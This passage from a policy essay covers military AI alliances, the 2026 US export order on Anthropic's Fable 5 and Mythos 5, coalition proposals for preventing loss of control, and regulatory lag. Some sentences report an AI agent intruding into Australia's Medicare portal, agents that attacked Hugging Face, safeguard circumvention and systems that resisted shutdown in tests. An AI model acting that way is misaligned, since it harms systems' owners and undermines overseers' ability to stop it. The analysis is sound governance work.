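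### AUKUS, Five Eyes and two looser groups

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its first pillar is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers advanced technology, including AI. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries used drones and ground vehicles together to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. The second pillar doesn't oblige any of the three to buy or deploy a particular system, but it has helped to change national law. Since 2024, much of the defence trade between them has needed no American export licence.

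The Pentagon launched the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 with the defence organisations of 12 other countries. Japan, South Korea and Israel took part, as did Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO. Members compare how they apply ethical principles, prepare data and train staff. The partnership has no treaty, and members do not promise to defend one another.

Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing arrangement between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their cyber agencies published joint advice on deploying AI systems securely in 2024, and in 2026 they warned of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Such advice can reach thousands of organisations that no defence ministry controls, but it is not binding.

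The United States launched the Pax Silica coalition in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It is not a military alliance. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia. The coalition's declaration is a political text, so each member still sets its own export and investment rules.

### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

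In June 2026 the United States cut its allies off from two of the most capable AI models in the world, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both developed by the American company Anthropic. They share the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has safeguards that restrict dangerous uses and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and was available to a limited group.

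US allies were already unhappy about access to the AI model Mythos. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American agencies had been testing it for cyber defence and digital espionage, and that in one government test it found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. EU institutions openly demanded access, but at first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate the model.

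On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either of two AI models. One of them, Fable 5, had been on general release for less than a week. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that another American company had warned officials that users could get round the safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported.

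Anthropic complied with the order but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which it said should not be "cause for recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The two sides had already fallen out that year, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, defended the order as protecting Americans and "international partners and allies", and ended with "America First. Always."

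American export controls had previously focused on chips and chipmaking equipment. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Mondaq says the legal argument was also new, because the department treated letting someone use a model as an export. One of the department's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Yet the licence rule applied to every foreign person, so an Estonian cyber defender formally needed the same permission as a Chinese one. Britain and Australia did not get an exception as AUKUS partners.

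The government began to relax the order two weeks later. A second letter, dated 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence rule for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so domestic companies came before allied governments. The same day, another American developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group at the government's request, and that it had shared the group's names with officials.

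Washington later removed the limits and allowed more allied access through an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing. But the episode had shown allies that a single letter to a company could cut off their access overnight. Stanciuc, citing Politico, describes allies arriving in Ankara frustrated about an issue that the official agenda would barely mention. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, told Politico that every capability available to adversaries was also available to allies if they moved first.

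Governments have a reasonable case for limiting access to a model that finds security flaws quickly, because each additional organisation that can use it makes a leak more likely. Allies also have a reasonable case for access. They share networks, so excluding one leaves part of the shared network weaker, and an attacker who can't break into an American system may get in through a less protected European one.

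Access had improved by November. Yeni Şafak lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland among OpenAI's partners. These arrangements still depend on an American company and on what the US government permits.

European governments are therefore looking for suppliers of their own. France's armed forces have a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French developer, which also works with the German defence company Helsing. The US government couldn't switch off a Mistral model by sending the company an order. However, a European substitute would probably be less capable than the leading American models, and Mistral trains on American chips. Isolated systems such as NATO's Google cloud would also be harder to disable from abroad, although NATO would still need Google for updates.

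### An ally that learned after 84 days

The OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, six days after the order to Anthropic. Australia learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Until then the government couldn't check its systems for damage or decide whether it faced an attack.

Australia is one of the United States' closest allies. The two countries have had a defence treaty since 1951, and Australia also belongs to AUKUS, Five Eyes, the AI Partnership for Defense and Pax Silica. None of these arrangements is known to require an ally or its companies to report an AI accident. They deal mainly with hostile states, shared technology and supplies, whereas this intrusion came from a private company in a friendly country. Like the channel to China, a duty to warn would work only if the company told its own government first.

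The United States announced that channel only fifteen days after Australia found out about the intrusion. A similar arrangement with allies should be easier to negotiate, because they already have secure lines and rules for protecting each other's secrets.

### Where the effort goes

| Purpose | Main activities | How firmly members are committed |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | NATO's purchases, DIANA and the Innovation Fund; AUKUS trials; Pax Silica | Contracts and planning targets |
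| Interoperability | Warfighting cloud; twelve-ally network; exchange of AI models in AUKUS | Mandatory standards on NATO's linked networks |
| Standards of use | Six principles; review board; AI Partnership for Defense | Political promises; stricter rules for NATO's own bodies |
| Defence against hostile AI | OpenAI's cyber models; Crossed Swords; Five Eyes advice | Mostly voluntary |
| Prevention of loss of control | Governability principle | Political promise, for military applications only |

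Adoption and interoperability get most of the money and have all the deadlines. Standards are more prominent in written strategy than in budgets or schedules. Of the nine outcomes in NATO's 2024 strategy, three concern adoption (uses for AI, its place in defence planning and a trained workforce), three concern standards (practical tools, testing and international norms) and one concerns interoperability. Another is about understanding AI, including how adversaries use it, and the last is about AI's convergence with other new technologies. None is specifically about loss of control, though good testing might catch some dangerous behaviour before deployment.

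NATO's measures of success show the same priorities. The indicators in its 2026 strategy include gains in effectiveness from AI, compatibility between systems, and built-in security and privacy controls, but not accidents or cases in which operators had to shut a system down. NATO may add other indicators in its detailed plans, but for now a commander who adopts AI quickly looks more successful by these measures than one who delays a system because it behaved strangely in a test.

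Defence against hostile AI seems to be the fastest-growing part of alliances' work on AI, judging by NATO's use of OpenAI's models. It also helps against accidents, because fixing a security flaw keeps out stray AI agents as well as spies. Many allies have also endorsed wider voluntary texts on military AI, such as the US-led Political Declaration, but these add no means of enforcement.

NATO's governability principle is useful because an armed force shouldn't deploy a drone it can't switch off. But the principle depends on the switch working, which is doubtful for systems like those that resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. It also covers only what allies develop or consider deploying for defence. Most frontier models begin as commercial products, and NATO's principles wouldn't require a company that lost control of one during training to tell the alliance.

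## Could an alliance or coalition reduce the risks from AI?

A coalition could reduce the risks from AI most if it included both the United States and China. Together with a few allies, they control nearly everything a country needs to build frontier AI, so they could limit its development without needing every other state to agree. An alliance of democracies could protect its members and delay China, but it might also give China more reason to race. A group without either superpower would have much less influence over the leading developers.

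### Who pays for protection that everyone shares?

An alliance provides a public good, which benefits every member, including those that did not help pay for it. If one ally discovers a dangerous AI project, the others are safer too. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that the largest member tends to bear a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits, and that the allies together buy too little protection.

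Suppose a large country and a small one can build monitoring stations to detect secret AI projects. Each station costs 5.5 and protects both countries.

| Station | Value to large country | Value to small country | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The large country builds four stations and stops, because a fifth would be worth only 4 to it. The small country would build one alone, but with four already in place it builds none. It gets a third of the benefits and pays nothing. Neither builds the fifth, although it would be worth 6 to them together. Both would gain if they split its cost in proportion to the benefits, with the large country paying two-thirds.

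NATO's budgets in 1964 roughly fitted the theory. The United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the correlation between the size of the economy and the share of income spent on defence was 0.49. An exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies spend more when their forces also serve purely national purposes.

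Most countries want AI for their own economies and armies, so they will pay for it without any pressure from allies. More of the benefit from safety research and inspections goes to other countries, so members are more likely to leave these to the United States. But the United States has a bargaining tool that it lacked in 1964. It can deny one ally access to an AI model while letting another use it, whereas it couldn't easily protect West Germany from the Soviet Union without also protecting Belgium.

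### Abandoned or dragged in

Allies also have two opposing fears about each other, which Snyder (1984) describes in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. A state that supports its ally too little may be abandoned in a crisis, while a state that supports it too firmly may face entrapment, Snyder's term for being drawn into a conflict over its ally's interests.

European governments experienced something like abandonment in June 2026, when the American order cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Any ally that hosts American data centres risks entrapment, since China might sabotage them in a dispute that didn't involve the host. Research on entrapment has usually focused on the stronger ally's fears, but Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that weaker allies can fear it too, because they have little control over what the stronger one does.

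These fears can also make it harder to compromise with a rival. Before 1914, according to Snyder, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey saw that closer ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany, but he did little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain. Snyder thought that the Cold War superpowers had more freedom to conciliate each other because they depended less on their allies. The United States and China probably have similar freedom today.

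Entrapment may be rarer than governments fear. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which a US promise emboldened an ally to behave aggressively and the United States then went to war for that ally. The United States has reduced this danger by attaching conditions to its promises. An AI alliance could do the same by supplying chips and models only to members that kept to agreed precautions.

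### Does the strongest effort count, or the weakest?

In the monitoring example, every station adds to the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that other shared goods depend on the smallest or the largest contribution. The economist Scott Barrett later made a similar distinction. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, illustrates it with polio and asteroids. Polio survives if one country fails to eliminate it, while one country with the right missile could divert an asteroid for everybody.

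Hirshleifer found that countries are less likely to neglect a shared good if the weakest effort determines everyone's protection, because a country that does less also lowers its own. They are more likely to neglect it if only the best effort counts, since each can wait for another to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed both predictions in experiments.

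Progress in research on controlling AI depends largely on the most successful team, because every developer could copy its method. Tracking smuggled chips depends more on everyone's combined effort. The security of a shared military network depends on its least protected member, since an attacker can enter there.

Preventing loss of control also depends on the weakest effort, at least among the states and companies capable of building a dangerous system, because one reckless project could harm everyone. But a country gains nothing by keeping polio, whereas a state may hope to win a decisive advantage by racing. Barrett separately classifies goods that countries provide by holding back, a category AI Impacts (2016) illustrates with nuclear non-proliferation. These goods are difficult to provide because many countries have strong reasons not to hold back. We can therefore infer little about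 a race to superintelligence from Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links.

An alliance can pay for research and guard its own networks without its rivals' cooperation. But to prevent a loss of control over AI, it would have to include or constrain every developer that could cause one. The main proposals differ in how they try to do this.

| Proposal | Who joins | What they pool | Whom they constrain | How they enforce |
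|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic "entente" | The United States and other democracies | Chip supply, military AI | China and other autocracies | Export controls, military strength, offers of access |
| MIRI's coalition | The United States, China and chip-producing states, then others | Monitoring, intelligence, control of chips | Members and outsiders | Sanctions, then disruption of projects |
| Middle-power pact | European states, Canada and similar countries | Market access, diplomacy | Companies that operate in their territory | Binding rules and legal liability |
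| Shared deterrence | Any willing states | Inspections, off-switches | Any dangerous project | Joint shutdown, with attack as a last resort |
| Joint development | The United States, its allies and companies | Computing power, researchers, money | Members' own developers | Control of shared facilities |

### Bargaining from a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed the entente in 2024. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) explains that the democracies would secure a lead in AI and then offer the benefits of AI to autocracies that refrained from aggression. AI might also defeat censorship, and better-informed citizens could then bring about democratic reforms.

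Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mostly need to avoid squandering it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, because restrictions on chips also hold back its Chinese competitors, but the strategic argument is still serious. If someone is going to have the most powerful AI, many people would prefer it to be a group of democracies that can check one another.

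But the offer has to be believable. Suppose China gives itself a 30% chance of catching up and values success at 10 and failure at 0. Racing is then worth 3. Accepting a share of the benefits worth 4 would be better only if China thought it had more than a 75% chance of receiving that share. As the democracies' lead grew, they would need China's cooperation less, so China would have more reason to doubt the promise.

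The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's security interests. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the magazine Current Affairs, objects that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look aggressive to another and prompt it to arm. Franklin (2026) considers the fear of Chinese totalitarianism broadly reasonable but doubts that an American victory would end the race, since China would gain nothing by giving up and might try even harder to catch up and take fewer precautions.

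Supporters of a coalition can reply that China would compete anyway, so the democracies would only lose their lead by holding back. Amodei cited DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as a reason to tighten export controls, whereas Goldstein and Salib (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that Chinese progress made collaboration the rational choice. Much depends on how long a lead would last, and even David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months would leave little time to negotiate a new political order.

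### What allied export controls did in the Cold War

The closest precedent for the entente's restrictions is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and later extended it to China. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods by consensus, and each enforced them under its own laws.

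This informality helped CoCom survive for more than four decades but also left gaps. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and computer controls that it could use to make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became a public scandal only in 1987. Members also quarrelled over the length of the lists, because European companies often had more trade to lose than American ones. The allies dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

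A version of CoCom for AI would have fewer suppliers to supervise. But China buys far more from the chip industry than the Soviet bloc did, and it has a large chip industry of its own. The controls would also have to cover cloud services, which let a customer use chips that never leave an allied country.

CoCom suggests that allies can slow a rival for a long time despite leaks. It is weaker evidence about safety, because its members restricted Soviet weapons technology while building their own nuclear arsenals. An entente with the same design could delay Chinese AI without making either side more careful.

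### A coalition with China inside

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) treats superintelligence itself as the enemy, so the United States and China would be on the same side. NATO tries to deter attackers by convincing them that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good. MIRI thinks deterrence can't work on everyone who wants superintelligence, because some powerful people and companies believe too strongly that they can win. The coalition it proposes would instead make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods.

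Rivals have joined forces before. Athens and Sparta fought together against Persia, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan, and the Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its annual economic output on the war. MIRI argues from this that states could also accept slower growth for a while to avoid extinction.

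Olson and Zeckhauser's theory gives this argument some support. They expect that in an all-out war, when countries want all the defence they can get, allies will no longer tend to leave the burden to the largest member. Britain kept up its own war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. If governments feared superintelligence as much as they feared Hitler, free-riding would be a smaller problem.

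But MIRI's list contains only coalitions that formed, so it can't show how often rivals fail to unite. Most of them also had a visible enemy with an army. MIRI accepts that superintelligence is not such an enemy and that the threat is not yet clear enough to everyone. Before the danger was obvious, members of the coalition it proposes would have to restrain their own companies and soldiers, which is closer to arms control than to fighting a common enemy.

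### Can control of chips replace universal membership?

MIRI argues that its coalition wouldn't need every country, because few places can produce advanced AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need.

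One government can block the supply of an essential part if a single company makes it, but if several countries make it, the controls are only as strong as those of the least strict country. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would cover all these suppliers. Members would keep their own chips in monitored data centres, so outsiders couldn't rent them secretly. Chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out.

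MIRI's proposal would also give outsiders reasons to join, including access to the coalition's computers for approved uses and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would face bans on their AI services. The Montreal Protocol used a similar method. Anomaly explains that once enough countries had signed, members imposed trade sanctions on those that refused, which discouraged free-riding. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change restricted only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without cutting their emissions.

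Anomaly adds that the ozone treaty had an easier task because cheap substitutes existed for the banned chemicals. The most capable AI may have no cheap substitute, and a state that expected great wealth or power from it might accept trade sanctions that no refrigerator manufacturer would have risked.

The claim is convincing for most small and medium-sized countries, but much weaker if China stays outside the coalition. China already has more AI computing power than any country except the United States, and is trying to reproduce every step of chip production. MIRI says China's progress is slow, which suggests that a coalition without China could gain time, but only a limited amount.

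Better algorithms could also weaken the controls. If they keep cutting the computing power a dangerous model needs by two-thirds a year, an outsider with 1% of today's requirement would have enough in a little over four years. MIRI expects an isolated state with few chips to take much longer, because it would have to do most of the research itself. The coalition would therefore forbid its citizens to help such projects abroad, and could arrest those who did, since even a few researchers who moved to an outside country could make a big difference to its programme.

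Force is the last resort. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could end human civilisation, a coalition with that record would fail. Attacks on computers in a nuclear-armed country such as Russia would carry the same risk of escalation as MAIM.

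### What could middle powers do without the superpowers?

Franklin, writing in February 2026 after President Trump had tried to take over Greenland, sees an opportunity in the rift between the United States and its allies. China had little reason to trust countries such as the United Kingdom while they followed Washington closely on security. If these countries act more independently, China may be more willing to discuss AI safety with them.

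Franklin proposes that these middle powers adopt binding rules for all AI companies operating in their territory, including a duty to report incidents. Developers would have to comply to reach customers there. The middle powers could also bring American and Chinese officials together to agree on warning signs and on ways to calm a crisis. Franklin admits that the plan depends on hope, especially about the Trump administration, but thinks a later American government might accept rules that other countries had already adopted.

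The EU's AI Act already uses market access this way. But the US and China arranged their incident channel without the middle powers, which suggests they don't always need a go-between.

Middle powers have a stronger tool in the supply chain, since the Netherlands and South Korea make products that American AI companies can't easily replace. But both countries rely on the United States for their defence. A Dutch government that withheld chipmaking machines to slow American AI would risk the abandonment that Snyder describes, so a threat to withhold them is hard to believe except in an emergency.

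### An off-switch in many hands

Several states could also share the power to stop a dangerous project, which would extend the MAIM idea that rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. In an ambitious version, an international body would gather most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, and a minority of members could vote to switch them off. This would give smaller states some protection against a superpower's project, and no government could prevent the shutdown of its own project by itself.

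The size of that minority matters a great deal. Suppose there are ten members, each with a 20% chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one and a 60% chance of recognising a project that really is dangerous. If their judgements are independent, the chances of a shutdown are:

| Members needed for a shutdown | Safe project | Dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 32% | 99% |
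| 5 | 3% | 83% |

Members that shared intelligence would make fewer independent mistakes, but they might all make the same one. The table also assumes that members vote honestly, but a state that was falling behind might vote to stop a safe project. If members kept the right to attack the sites on their own as a last resort, the first row would apply to attacks as well as shutdowns, and a high threshold for switching off computers would do little to stop a nervous government from attacking.

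### A joint programme that one member could dominate

Allies could instead develop frontier AI together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. The partnership would carry out the largest training runs under common supervision, giving its member companies and countries less reason to race each other. This part of the plan has support from the game-theory models in which competitors usually take more care when there are fewer of them.

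Countries outside the partnership might see it as an attempt to dominate them. Belfield partly addresses this by adding an international agency to monitor national rules and an agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would let countries obtain advanced chips if they accepted strict oversight. China might still refuse an arrangement in which its main rival led the development programme.

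The allies would also have to worry about their leader, the United States, which has most of the computing power and showed with its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it was willing to cut off allies. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns that this kind of imbalance leaves decisions on safety to a few governments and companies. Allies would have more influence if some of the programme's data centres were on their territory and the most important decisions needed their consent. The United States might object that it could build the same system alone. The allies' best answer would be that they supply essential equipment and that a shared programme would frighten fewer countries.

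Armed forces would probably want to use whatever the programme produced, as NATO's enthusiasm for AI suggests. A coalition could try to avoid a dispute over this by banning only superintelligence and letting members use existing AI in war. But it would still have to count and inspect the chips in military data centres, where governments are least willing to admit foreigners.

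## Are institutions falling behind AI?

Institutions are falling behind AI in at least one measurable way. In early 2026, the best models could complete tasks about 200 times as long as the best models could three years earlier, while the EU's AI law took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. But slow procedure explains only part of the gap. Governments have acted within days when they wanted to, and some international rules are missing because powerful states oppose them.

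### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*. He distinguished a society's tools and machines from the laws, customs and beliefs people use to adapt to them. When the machines change first, problems build up until people adjust the rest. One of Ogburn's examples was industrial accidents in the United States. Factories installed dangerous machinery in the late nineteenth century, but courts kept applying liability rules from an age of hand tools until states began passing workers' compensation laws around 1910.

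David Collingridge of the University of Aston explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such delays are hard to avoid. Early in the life of a technology, a government could easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma. A rule in 2022 that kept AI agents off the internet would have disrupted almost nobody, because hardly anyone used them, but few people could have said what the rule was for. The same rule today would disrupt many businesses.

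*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that these risks are hard to control in large part because the harms of innovation, unlike its benefits, tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". Governments have tried to assess technologies in advance, but the assessments have rarely guided decisions as intended, and some have become mere paperwork. Environmental regulators therefore often have to regulate products that are already in use.

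*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) calls the modern version of this delay the "pacing problem". It argues that the problem is getting worse because technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are slowing down. The writer Larry Downes had similarly written in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally" (quoted in an essay in The Bridge, 2018).

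Legislators can also write a law as if nothing will change. In 1990 the US Congress set requirements for states according to how far their air exceeded the ozone limit of the time. Under the same law, the Environmental Protection Agency had to review that limit regularly. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense, and lawsuits followed.

Marchant and colleagues offer much better evidence for technology than for law. They can count transistors and DNA sequences, but they rely mainly on individual cases and complaints from experts in each field to show that the law is falling behind. Researchers also dispute how much American rule-making has slowed.

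### What would have to be true

Applied to AI, the pacing problem is an argument with four premises:

- The AI capabilities that matter for safety are growing very quickly.
- Governments take years to write and apply new rules, and they aren't getting much faster.
- Existing rules don't deal well with the new capabilities.
- The harm done in the meantime is serious or hard to reverse.

If all four are true, slow institutions leave people in growing danger. But if existing law works well, it matters little that new law takes years. And if a government can easily repair the harm afterwards, it can wait and learn.

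### How quickly are AI's abilities growing?

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, measures how long a skilled person needs for various tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. The horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The horizon therefore grew roughly 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. Between 2019 and 2025, the average doubling time was about seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that it has recently been about four months.

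METR warns against reading too much into the latest figures. It estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. This hardly changes the pacing problem, because a 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks of progress at the recent pace. The 16-hour ceiling is a bigger limitation, because METR can't tell from measurements above it whether growth has continued at the same speed.

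The measure also has limits that better tasks wouldn't remove. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, unlike much real work. A model that fails half the time isn't reliable enough to do a 12-hour job unsupervised. A longer horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous, but an agent that can work longer without help can also do more damage before anyone notices. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages for five days.

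### How long do rules take?

The EU's AI Act shows how many steps separate a proposal from a duty that someone can enforce.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agree on the main terms |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices begin to apply |
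| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine developers of those models |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, begin to apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin to apply (originally August 2027) |

The Act took a little over 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and its last major duties will apply more than seven years after the proposal. The slow negotiations may have made it a better law. The Commission's original draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose and had no special rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the draft, during the negotiations, so legislators could still add rules for models that have no single purpose.

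The EU moved much faster to postpone the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so the postponement was partly a political choice.

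The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a fast environmental treaty. Governments began formal negotiations in December 1986, signed the treaty in September 1987 and brought it into force in January 1989. But they signed it 13 years after two chemists warned, in 1974, that the chemicals it restricts could destroy ozone.

Agreeing to limit the spread of nuclear weapons took longer. Ireland proposed measures in 1958, and the UN General Assembly called for an agreement in 1961. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, 25 years after the first nuclear test. By then five countries had tested a bomb, and two of them, France and China, didn't join the treaty until 1992. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, which suggests that a treaty can be useful even if it comes too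 late to stop the first states.

### Six doublings in two years

Suppose governments need two years to negotiate a treaty on AI, and AI can complete 12-hour tasks when the talks begin. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 64 (six doublings) during the talks, to about 19 weeks of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 11 (about 3.4 doublings), to a little over three weeks.

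The table applies the same calculation to other periods, showing how much task length would grow if AI kept up each pace throughout the step.

| Step | Time taken | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol: start of talks to signature | 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| AI Act: postponement of the first high-risk duties | 16 months | 4.9 times | 16 times |
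| Non-Proliferation Treaty: signature to entry into force | 20 months | 7 times | 32 times |
| Autonomous weapons: the experts' current mandate | 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |
| Council of Europe convention: opening for signature to earliest entry into force | 29 months | 18 times | 150 times |
| AI Act: proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 48 times | 860 times |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because growth might slow down if developers run short of chips, electricity or data, or speed up if AI takes over more AI research. This uncertainty matters more for slow procedures. The two estimates differ by a factor of two for the Montreal talks but by a factor of 18 for the AI Act, so people who negotiate for three years can't know even roughly what kind of AI they are writing rules for.

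However, how much the delay matters depends on what the rule says, so it can't be inferred from a 64-fold increase in task length alone. A duty to report a serious accident within a day would make as much sense for an agent that works for a month as for one that works for an hour, but a rule that a person must check every step the agent takes would soon become impractical.

### What existing law can do

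Much of the law applies whatever tools people use. Fraud is illegal whether a criminal or a model writes the email. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT launched, Italy's data protection authority blocked it under a general privacy law from 2018, without having to wait for the AI Act. The authority lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI had made changes.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law "must not chase" technology, however fast it moves. It supports letting judges apply general principles to new cases, because legislators are bad at predicting technology and companies may gain control of the agencies that regulate them.

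Early rules can lock in a mistake, and the law can then lag behind science by being too strict. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later learned that about half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held them to the text of the law, which Congress did not change until 1996.

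The AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk could instead become too high. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about a tenth as many two years later, far below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model individually.

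But judges are slow too. In 2001 an American appeals court ruled on conduct by Microsoft from six years earlier, a gap the court compared to an eternity in the computer industry. Courts also mostly act after someone has suffered harm. That works reasonably well for a faulty product, whose maker can pay compensation, but it would be little use after a catastrophe. A court in Australia also cannot easily decide how a laboratory in California runs its tests. General law handles ordinary harms within one country well, but the dangers that call for cooperation between states are mostly of a different kind.

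### Does "lag" hide a choice?

Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race in which technology always beats the law. It treats both as single things that move along a track, she says, though nobody has explained how to measure the law's position. Many inventions need no legal change at all, such as the electric can opener. Where a new technology does cause trouble, she finds four different problems, and each has an equivalent in AI:

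- **Special laws may be necessary.** Australia had no rule that made an AI company report dangerous behaviour, so the government's review recommended one.
- **The application of existing law may be uncertain.** American officials treated access to a model as an export in June 2026, a legal argument that was new.
- **A rule may cover too much or too little.** A computing threshold may miss a smaller model that is just as capable.
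- **The reason for a rule may disappear.** Rules that sort systems by intended purpose assume that each system has one.

This list is more useful than a general complaint that law is slow, because it helps show which institution can fix each problem. A court or regulator can settle an uncertainty by interpreting a legal text, but creating a new duty usually requires a legislature.

Other critics think the metaphor protects those who benefit from new technology. The University of Oxford's notice for its 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures describes the usual view as one in which "facts and artifacts come first and norms afterwards". Describing the law as late implies that it only has to catch up. *The Social Costs of Innovation*, a notice for another lecture, says that lawyers who speak of "law lag" can avoid asking whether a technological change is desirable.

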